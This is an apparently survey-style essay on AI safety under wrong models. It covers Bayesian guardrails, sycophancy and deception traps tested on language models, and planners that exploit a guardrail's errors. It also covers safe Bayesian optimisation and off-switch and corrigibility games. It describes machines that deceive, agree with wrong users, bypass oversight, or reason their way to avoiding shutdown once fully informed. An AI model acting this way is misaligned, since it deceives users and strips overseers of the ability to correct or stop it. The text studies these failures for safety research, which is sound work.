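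Sometimes the agent never settles on one theory. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that watches a fair coin but considers only two theories, both of which treat the coin as biased. Suppose the first theory is that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the second is that it lands tails 70% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. A lead of ten heads makes the agent more than 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side leads by ten or more about 37% of the time. The lead will later reverse, and the agent will become just as sure of the opposite. If only one of these theories predicted harm from an action, the guardrail would repeatedly drop that theory and then restore it.

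### Harmful habits that the data support

An agent's actions determine which data it gets, so an agent with a wrong theory can act in ways that produce only evidence for that theory. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies an economic theory of such cases to language models. One of its examples is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong.

The agent can agree with a user or correct them. Suppose users reward agreement 60% of the time and correction 90% of the time, so correction is better. The agent assumes that the two are opposites: if agreement earns a reward with probability θ, correction earns one with probability 1 − θ. No value of θ fits both true rates. If the agent agrees in a share s of cases, the value that best fits its data is

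θ = 0.6s + (1 − 0.9)(1 − s)

An agent that always agrees with users learns θ = 0.6. This matches its experience exactly, but the agent wrongly concludes that correction would be rewarded only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects users learns θ = 0.1, which likewise supports its habit, so it keeps correcting them.

In this model, honesty is the only stable outcome if users reward correction more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. If they reward both less than half the time, the agent switches back and forth between correcting and agreeing, because each habit produces evidence for the other. Xu and colleagues contrast this agent with one whose beliefs are correct, which is honest whenever correction earns more reward than agreement.

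That comparison overstates the effect of misspecification, because part of it is due to a lack of experience. An agent that treated the two reward rates as separate unknowns could also never try correcting anyone, if it expected corrections to earn too little reward, but a few trials would fix that. The misspecified agent would still prefer agreement even if it corrected users in 10% of cases, because its best fit would be θ = 0.55. It would then predict a reward for 45% of its corrections when 90% earned one, so a monitor could detect the error even though the agent's learning did not fix it.

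The same false link could defeat a Bayesian guardrail. After enough rewarded agreements, the candidate set would lose every theory in which correction earns 90%, even though the agent had never corrected anyone. If θ were a chance of harm instead of a reward, evidence about a familiar action could likewise eliminate the true theory about an untried one.

In another of their models, which concerns deception, the data do contradict the agent's beliefs. Successful deception is worth 100, getting caught is worth −100, and honesty is worth 10, so deception is the better choice if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the agent cannot believe that this chance is above 10%. If it is really 90%, the agent is usually caught, but it settles on 10% as the closest available belief and values deception at 80, when the true value is −80.

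Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy test, each model saw its ten most recent choices and rewards and tried to maximise a user satisfaction score. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted honesty, and switched choices most often where users seldom rewarded either choice. That switching is weak evidence for the theory, since an agent that simply changes its answer after a failure would show the same pattern.

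For the deception test, the researchers used system prompts to create overconfident, pessimistic and conflicted agents. The overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to get caught, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The models held to the beliefs in their prompts against the evidence, but this doesn't show that a trained model's own beliefs resist evidence in the same way.

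Their remedy is to design agents that cannot hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. An agent that always puts the chance of getting caught at 90% or more will not deceive for a gain of 100, whatever the evidence. This deliberately misspecifies the agent's beliefs, and whether it prevents deception depends on the stakes. If success were worth 10,000, the same agent could choose to deceive, because deception would seem worthwhile at any chance of getting caught below about 99%.

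### Accurate predictions and untried actions

A guardrail for a complex world would have to use a trained model in place of an exact posterior. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies what such a model's accuracy in training implies for the actions an agent later chooses. In its simplest example, a safe action earns a reward half the time and an untried action would earn it 90% of the time, but the model predicts 10% for the untried action. The model makes no error on the training data, which contain only the safe action. An agent that uses the model therefore chooses the safe action and loses an average of 0.4 in reward per choice.

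That agent is merely too cautious. Errors that make an agent too bold are more dangerous, because an agent that plans tends to choose the actions its model overrates. Suwandi describes an agent that makes a series of two-way choices. Every series earns a reward with probability ½ except one, which earns it with probability ¼ but which the model rates at ¾. With 20 choices, random behaviour during training produces that series about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the model's average error. When the agent plans, it picks that series because the model rates it highest.

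To limit the damage, Suwandi compares how often the agent's plan and the training behaviour reach each situation. Let η be the model's excess error in training, in bits per episode, and choose a number c of at least 1. Let q be the chance that the plan takes the agent into a situation, and an action there, that it reaches more than c times as often as the training behaviour did. If the total reward is between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of the plan's value is wrong by at most

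q + √(½ · ln 2 · c · η)

If η = 0.0001, c = 100 and q = 2%, the error is at most about 8 percentage points. For the series of 20 choices, the bound is 0.52 and the actual error is 0.5. Engineers may be unable to estimate q from the data they have. The bound also applies only to error relative to an ideal Bayesian predictor, which may itself be wrong about the world.

Low average error is especially weak evidence about emergencies. If a situation arises in one episode in 1,000, the model's error there can be 1,000 times its average. A model with an excess error of a thousandth of a bit per episode could therefore assign a 50% probability to an event that is certain in that situation. If an environment has a low prior and the agent seldom tried the relevant action in training, the two factors can multiply. Suwandi proves that this happens in infinitely many computable environments.

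A learned agent can also fail even if it defers to a human mentor exactly when an ideal agent would. In one of Suwandi's examples, neither agent defers, but in one possible world the ideal agent's action always succeeds and the learned agent's always fails.

### Open problems

Bengio and colleagues list six problems to solve before their bounds can protect a real system.

| Problem | Possible approach |
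|---|---|
| The guardrail may block far too much | Learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour |
| Exact posteriors take too much computation | Train a neural network to estimate them |
| The guardrail must find the most alarming plausible theory while the agent waits | Train a network to propose such theories |
| A complete theory of the world is too large to use | Derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong |
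| Developers describe harm in ordinary language | Keep several interpretations, each with a probability |
| The trained estimator will make mistakes | None yet; they ask how to correct for its errors conservatively |

The last problem is the most serious for an agent that plans. If the agent learns which actions pass the guardrail, it may come to favour actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, as Suwandi's planner favoured the one series that its model overrated. Partial theories, such as infra-Bayesian hypotheses, might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

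### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to develop this line of work. The governments of Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes the aim as building an AI without goals of its own that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Such a system could check the actions of less trustworthy agents and reject those likely to cause harm.

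*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Its training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. A separate guardrail compares the predicted risk of giving an answer with the predicted risk of withholding it. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set amount. For example, an answer that increases the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by about 2.3. This comparison helps when every option carries some risk, because a danger that exists either way does not block an answer.

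The new guardrail uses one posterior probability, averaged over theories, rather than the most pessimistic candidate theory. It should therefore block fewer actions than the 2024 version, but a true theory with a low posterior is no longer enough to block an action.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper is about hidden goals. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

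P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group the possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as resting on assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee", and says that Bengio and colleagues' paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

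The theorem does not cover agents built on top of the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, such as misjudging whether production used a volume. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant dangers.

They still require that the class contain at least one correct model and that every model have a positive prior. They defend this by letting theories be computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. That makes it much more plausible that the class contains a correct model, but a long program would start with a tiny prior, and a trained network has to approximate the posterior with limited computation. When the approximation is poor, they recommend wider safety margins and withholding more answers.

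## Safe optimisation that relies on a bound nobody can check

The Bayesian guardrail's guarantee holds only if the true theory is on its list. SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes machines by trial and error, needs only an upper limit on one number, which an engineer must supply. But nobody knows how to calculate that number for a real machine, and if the limit is too low, the algorithm may try dangerous settings.

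### Tuning a machine without breaking it

An engineer is tuning a drone's controller, which includes setting how strongly the motors respond when the drone tilts. She flies the drone with one setting, scores the flight, then tries another. Flights take time and wear out the machine, so she wants few of them, and none may end in a crash. Let f(x) be the true score of setting x. Every setting she tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. She doesn't know f, and her measurements of it are noisy.

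Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt for such problems in 2015. Researchers have since used it and its variants to tune robots and deep brain stimulation. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe its steps:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that she already knows is safe.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of unknown functions, gives every setting an estimated score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The model relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the scores of two settings are related.
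3. The algorithm draws a confidence band from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x). The factor β sets its width.
4. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it has a lower band edge of at least h + L·d(x, x′). Here d is the distance between the two settings, and L is a limit on how steeply f can change.
5. Within the safe set, the algorithm picks out the settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set. It tries whichever has the widest band, updates the model, and returns to step 3.

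Suppose the lower edge at a safe setting is 0.6 above the threshold and L is 2 per unit. Every setting within 0.3 units then joins the safe set. The set spreads outwards but cannot cross a wide unsafe gap, so SafeOpt looks for the best setting it can reach safely.

### The guarantee and the norm

If the bands contain f at every setting after every trial, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. Theorists have proved that they do, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

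β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, I is the identity matrix, and K is a table of kernel values for the settings tried so far. An engineer can choose, calculate or measure everything in the second term. The difficulty is B, an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the set of functions that can be built from the kernel.

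The norm measures how large f is and how sharply it varies, relative to the kernel. *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) describes it as the function's complexity, with a smaller norm meaning a function that is smoother or fits the kernel better. Suppose two neighbouring settings have a kernel value of 0.98, where 1 would mean that they always score the same. A function that equals 1 at both settings has a norm of at least √(2/1.98), or about 1. If the function instead equals 1 at one setting and −1 at the other, its norm is at least √(2/0.02), or 10.

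The engineer can use two scores to prove that the norm is at least 1, or at least 10, but cannot put an upper limit on it, because f may drop sharply somewhere they have not measured.

### Why engineers cannot supply the bound

Mathematicians can write the norm in many ways, for example as a kind of energy that gives rapid oscillations a large weight. Fiedler and colleagues went through these descriptions and found none that engineers could use to turn realistic knowledge about a machine into a number. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) call the norm "impossible to reliably bound" from established engineering knowledge.

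A tiny change in a machine's settings can make its performance drop sharply. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a at each step. With a = 0.9999 the distance shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it keeps growing. Such an enormous change in the score makes the norm large. The drop also lies at the edge of the unsafe region, where the engineer must not experiment. She can't find B by trial and error either, because the safety of the trials depends on B.

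According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of avoided the problem by using a rule of thumb, often a constant β of 2, 3 or 4. SafeOpt needs the band to contain the score at all settings at once. A β of 2 makes the band extend two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which covers the score at any one setting about 95% of the time, and only if the Gaussian process model is correct.

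### What happened when the bound was wrong

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set each safety threshold slightly below the function's average, so that some settings were safe and others were not. They ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with fresh noise each time and 20 trials per run, and set δ to 1%. Final performance measures the algorithm's best guess on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's true maximum.

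| Algorithm | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

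The theorem limits the risk of an unsafe trial to 1% for each function separately. With B set to a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function included an unsafe trial. Fewer than 1% of all runs were unsafe, so an engineer who looked only at the average would miss this failure. An engineer with one machine cannot tell beforehand whether it resembles the worst function.

A generous bound prevented unsafe trials but often prevented all progress, because the formula for β makes the band widen as B grows. The model assumed a noise variance of 0.01, so σ at a setting is still about 0.1 after one measurement there. The band then reaches at least B/10 to each side, which is 1 for the correct bound and 2 for B = 20. In the main comparison, noise shifted each measurement by at most 0.01, so the band was about a hundred times wider than the measurement error. If the starting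 setting scores only 1.5 above the threshold, one measurement with B = 20 cannot add any neighbour to the safe set. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a bound five times the true norm left the algorithm with no setting to try.

The bound must be large enough to be safe but small enough to be useful, as with the uncertainty sets of robust control. Advice to err on the side of caution does not help much, because an engineer who has no idea of the norm cannot tell whether a bound of 20 is cautious or reckless.

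### Replacing the norm with a slope limit

The last row of the table is for LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which Fiedler and colleagues designed to be safe without the norm. It requires a slope limit L, known to mathematicians as a Lipschitz constant, and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a safe setting x has a measured score y, LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set when

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

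The proof is that the true score at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least h. If both limits are right, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, and this guarantee has no failure probability δ. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can only waste trials.

SafeOpt and LoSBO both need the Lipschitz bound L. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO doesn't need a bound on the norm or a correct kernel, and its only stricter assumption is that noise stays within a hard limit E. SafeOpt's theorem allows normally distributed noise, which has no such limit. An engineer could still set E to four standard deviations, which leaves about a 0.06% chance that noise raises any of 20 measurements by more than E.

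LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt because its margin at a measured setting is E, which was 0.02 in the main comparison, instead of 1 or more. Fiedler and colleagues chose 0.02 although the noise never exceeded 0.01. With E = 0.01, a setting exactly at the threshold could produce a score just below it, and the engineer might make an unnecessary emergency stop.

Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the hidden function itself and added 10%, which guaranteed that the premise was true, so their experiments don't show how well engineers can choose L. They suggest that engineers could derive it from physics or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) also calls finding a slope limit "not trivial", though it reports that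 engineers have used the method to tune a car's steering controller. If the score falls more steeply than L near the edge of stability, LoSBO can try settings that make the system unstable.

LoSBO's other drawback is the lack of a proof that it will explore well. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, although they never saw this happen.

### Estimating the norm from data

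Tokmak and colleagues keep SafeOpt's bands but estimate B as the trials proceed. Their program generates many random functions that pass through the measurements, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each. PACSBO, the 2024 version, sets B to the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. Its premise is that the true norm is no larger than the average over infinitely many such functions.

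The estimates start high and fall as more data come in. In one example with a true norm of 1, PACSBO required a bound of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Because a large bound can stop exploration, PACSBO also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the settings it has tried, where the function may be smoother.

The 2025 version by Tokmak and colleagues assumes instead that the true norm and the simulated norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The program generates 1,000 functions and ranks their norms. It may discard nearly 80 of the largest and use the next one as B. With 99% confidence, the probability that B is at least as large as the true norm is 90% or more. When δ is 1%, the guarantee that a whole run is safe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. It therefore allows about an 11% chance of an unsafe trial, compared with 1% under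 SafeOpt's guarantee.

In a test on 200 functions with norms from 1 to 10, the estimate was too low only twice. But Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions in much the same way as the simulated ones, so the premise was close to true by design. Their test on a real pendulum, which a motor has to balance upright, is more persuasive. The program improved the pendulum's controller over 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

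Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from nature's distribution of functions, so the simulated functions act as a prior. They also admit that PACSBO's premise can fail, especially if the true norm is very large and there are few measurements, which is the situation of an engineer who has not yet noticed a sharp drop.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) presents a newer method, which estimates the norm from how quickly its known lower limit rises as measurements become denser. For a sine curve with a norm of 64.69, the method gave an estimate of 64.73 and an upper limit of 65.03. But it needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid, up to 513 points for a function of one variable, and every point must be safe to measure. This suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow control program with a faster copy,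 since she can run the slow program on a computer as often as she likes, but it doesn't help her choose a drone's first flights.

### Allowing a fixed share of unsafe trials

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, require no premise about the shape of f. In return, the engineer must accept some unsafe trials, because without any such premise the first step away from a known safe setting could be unsafe. She chooses a permitted share, such as 10%, and the program adjusts its caution to stay within it. It keeps a running score Δ and updates it after each trial:

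Δ_new = Δ + η(e − a)

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the size of the adjustment, and a is slightly below the permitted share. A higher Δ widens the band. If Δ reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, and the program returns to the settings the engineer knew were safe at the start.

Suppose she permits 30% of 50 trials to be unsafe, with η = 2 and Δ starting at 0. Then a is about 0.28, and one unsafe trial raises Δ to 1.45. The program makes one trial at a known safe setting, which lowers Δ to 0.90, and then explores again with β at about 1.6. When Δ is 0 or below, β is zero, so after a long series of safe trials the program explores with no margin, using up its allowance of unsafe trials to find better settings.

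Zhang and colleagues tested the conformal method with a badly chosen kernel. It stayed within the 30% limit and found a setting that scored 97.5% of the best possible. SafeOpt's setting scored 94.5%, and SafeOpt ran unsafe trials despite its guarantee of none. In another test, where SafeOpt's assumptions were true, the two methods found about equally good settings, but the conformal method was allowed to make 10% of its trials unsafe.

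The method still needs feedback on whether each trial was safe. If that feedback is noisy, the method also requires a limit on how often large errors occur. It counts all unsafe trials equally, however much damage they do. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the method recommended films, and a trial counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. A 10% rate of unsafe trials is tolerable there, but not for a drone that a single crash would destroy.

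### Choosing a premise that someone can judge

| Method | Premise about the function | Unsafe trials the guarantee permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Norm at most B, correct kernel, slope at most L | 1% chance of any in a run, as tested | Often cannot start |
| LoSBO | Slope at most L | None, if noise stays within E | No proof that it explores well |
| Norm estimation (2025) | Its norm is a typical draw from the simulated norms | About 11% chance of any in a run, as tested | A weaker guarantee |
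| Online conformal prediction | None | A chosen share of all trials | Some trials may be unsafe |

For a machine that must not fail even once, LoSBO's premise is the best of these if someone can justify the slope limit. It is logically weaker than SafeOpt's premise. With a smooth kernel like the one in the experiments, any limit on the norm implies a limit on the slope, but not the reverse. For example, the function |x| is never steeper than 1, but its norm under that kernel is infinite.

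It is also easier to discuss. An agent that tunes a drone could report that its flights are safe if changing the gain by 0.1 never lowers the score by more than 0.2 and the score is accurate to within 0.05. A control engineer can compare the first condition with a simulation or the physics of the motors, and may know of a resonance that makes it false. She could not do the same with a report that the flights are safe if the norm is at most 10.

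Measurements can refute either premise but cannot confirm it. If two scores differ by more than L·d + 2E, at least one of LoSBO's limits is wrong, and a set of scores can likewise prove that the norm exceeds B. But the function may be steepest in the unsafe region, so the first measurement to contradict a premise may come from a crash. The engineer therefore has to rely mostly on knowledge from outside the trials.

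*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm. An agent that uses such a method should report B as a guess unless someone can explain where it came from. If nobody can justify a slope limit either, the agent should keep to settings already known to be safe, or ask the engineer how many unsafe trials she would accept.

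## The off-switch game when the machine's model of people is wrong

An agent that cannot justify a safety premise can ask a person before it acts, but whether it sees a reason to ask depends on what it believes about people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple model of a machine that a person can switch off. It proves that the machine gains by leaving the decision to her if it is unsure what she wants and expects her to choose well. If the machine is wrong about what she wants or how well she chooses, it may not ask when it should.

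### Three moves

The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. She knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine wants whatever is best for her, and it moves first:

- It can act at once, bypassing her oversight. The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then allows it, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

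A rational person allows the action exactly when U is positive. Let Δ be what the machine expects to gain by waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves. Then

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is the advantage of waiting over switching off, and the second is its advantage over acting at once. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than either alternative. If the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

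Suppose the machine gives an 80% chance to U = 10 and a 20% chance to U = −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting is better only because her choice depends on U. If the switch instead turned the machine off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would do better to act at once.

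### A person who makes mistakes

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any beliefs and any rate of human error. If the person in the example chooses correctly with probability p, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × p − 0.2 × 20 × (1 − p) = 12p − 4

This is more than 4 if p is above two thirds, so the machine should consult someone who is right 90% of the time but not one who is right 60% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

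The kind of mistake matters too. Suppose a person approves every good action but refuses only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Waiting is then worth about 4.5, slightly more than acting. But this game has no penalty for waiting. If each question reduced her payoff by 1, the machine would do better not to ask.

The machine also has to be uncertain by the right amount. Suppose the true chance of harm is still 20%, but the machine estimates it at 0.1%, and the person is right 95% of the time. The machine values acting at 9.97 and waiting at 9.49, so it acts, because it estimates that the person is more likely to block a good action than to prevent a harmful one. Given the true chance of harm, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7.4.

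Making the machine less sure of everything is not a good remedy. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They left the effects of a misspecified model to future work.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a game in which programmers sometimes make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. A hidden number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 to her if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1 in both cases. She orders one of the two actions, and the machine treats her order as evidence about θ before it chooses.

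In 10% of machines, the programmers typed a plus instead of the minus. A faulty machine values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. It is still uncertain about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice.

In 5% of games, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. Each of these games loses 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does. Letting her order a shutdown after the machine has chosen the risky action does not help, because a faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping.

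Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down when ordered to, without first working out whether shutting down is a good idea. The person can now order the safe action every time, and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one anyway.

| Machine | θ | Share of games | Best result without hard-coded shutdown | Result with it, under these orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
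| Working | 0 | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| Working | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | −1.05 | 0.9 |

The result depends on the 10% figure, which is invented. If fewer than about 6% of machines were faulty, the game would have a positive value even without the hard-coded shutdown. The result also assumes that stopping does no harm. If a shutdown had a value below −9 instead of 0, the orders in the table would also lose value on average. Carey shows that the hard-coded response has other limits, and that simple changes to the machine's rewards do not reliably remove them.

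The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the machine's beliefs about U are correct, so none of this contradicts it. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, including those where the machine's beliefs are mistaken. He argues that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate (the rate at which the machine devalues later rewards) could cause the same problem.

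### When disobedience helps

A machine's owner may not want it to obey every order, even if it can be made to. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In their model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as a route's length and cost. The person knows the weights and the machine does not. She gives an order at each step, and is more likely to order better actions:

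P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β)

When β is close to 0, she nearly always orders the best action, and when β is large, her orders are almost random. The machine estimates the weights from her orders and takes the action that looks best. For example, after a hundred orders for quick routes, it may treat a single order for a slow route as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues prove that a machine with correct beliefs does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person giving orders never makes mistakes. As the machine learns, it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best available. The worse her orders are, the more it gains in the end by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly from them.

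The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. A mistake about β does not harm a machine that uses maximum likelihood, which chooses the weights that make the orders so far most probable. The mistake multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the same action still comes out best. The ideal Bayesian machine is more sensitive to the mistake, because β determines how heavily it weighs the orders against its prior.

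In simulations with ten actions, machines whose models left out features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often, and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient and still learned the right weights in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a machine too many features rather than too few.

### A test for missing features

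Suppose three routes take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and a machine's model of the passenger's preferences includes only travel time. If the passenger orders the 30-minute route, no weight on time can explain her choice, because someone who likes short trips would choose the 20-minute route and someone who likes long ones would choose the 40-minute route. She may want to pass a shop, but the model has no feature for shops.

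Milli and colleagues use such orders to test the machine's model. The machine obeys its first B orders, and for each one it checks whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. A model with enough features can nearly always explain a single order. If more than a small share of the orders remain unexplained, the machine concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

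With B = 10, machines that used the test did better than those that didn't when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But with only ten orders, a flawed model that fails to explain one order in five still has about an 11% chance of explaining them all. The machine also runs the test only once, so it would not detect if the passenger later began to care about something new.

Carey describes a mistake that more orders would not reveal. Suppose the machine has a single label for two different actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one. Whenever the person orders the good action, the machine records an order for that label, which its model predicts perfectly. It passes the test because the test detects orders that don't fit the machine's model, and the error is in how the machine records the orders. It then does the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action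 were shutting down, the machine would never shut down.

### A machine that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might prefer to disable its off switch, learn more and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general argument that uncertainty about human preferences does not make a very capable machine accept shutdown.

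Suppose a machine considers three possible accounts of what people want and begins to act on the first. It sees people moving to switch it off and concludes that the second or third account must be correct, with equal probability. If it compromises between them, the outcome scores 40 out of 100 under either. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want less skillfully than the machine could, and the outcome scores 60. So far, the machine should prefer to be shut down.

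But the machine can also keep running, find out which account is correct, and act on it. If this scores 90, it is better than shutting down. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has nothing more to learn from people. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Shutting down was worthwhile only because people would behave differently depending on what they wanted. Their behaviour is therefore evidence of which account is correct, and a machine that can watch them can learn from it. Designers might try to make the machine believe that it can never find out, but if it believed that people's behaviour carried no information, it would also have no reason to defer to them.

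How serious this is depends on the prior. If the machine's list includes what people really want and the evidence can identify it, the machine ends up with the right aims, and shutting it down would lose something of value. Arbital accepts that a prior which reliably led to the right aims would reduce the problem to building a machine with that prior. But if the prior gives zero probability to what people really want, the scores of 60 and 90 are both based on a wrong account of what they want. People's protests cannot correct that account, just as late trips could not make the delivery agent believe that a bridge had collapsed.

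Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that has decided to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such a machine might ask people many questions without ever asking whether they want paperclips. Reporting how uncertain it is would therefore help little. The machine should list the preferences it considers possible, so that people can see what is missing.

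The argument concerns what a machine does once it has finished learning about human values. While it still has much to learn, and cannot learn it faster without people, it has a reason to keep asking them. To keep deferring once it has finished, it would have to believe that its own way of learning about values leads to the wrong answer, even after it has allowed for that possibility. Arbital says this requires new ideas, because an ordinary reasoner treats any sign of error as more evidence, updates on it, and trusts the result.

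### Core Safety Values

Designers can also make deference a goal in itself, so that the machine does not have to infer it from uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes this approach. ("Corrigible" means open to correction and shutdown.) The machine maximises a weighted sum of five scores, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. waiting for approval
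2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to wait. The machine therefore waits even if it is sure what the person wants and even if she often makes mistakes.

A real machine would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the machine acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes an irreversible effect. For a single decision, he proves that

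P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Here ε_ctrl is how far the machine's plan falls short of the best possible total score, and ε_model is the largest error in the learned score. C is 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, where the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the least the machine loses by acting or switching off without approval, by lying, and by causing an irreversible effect, respectively.

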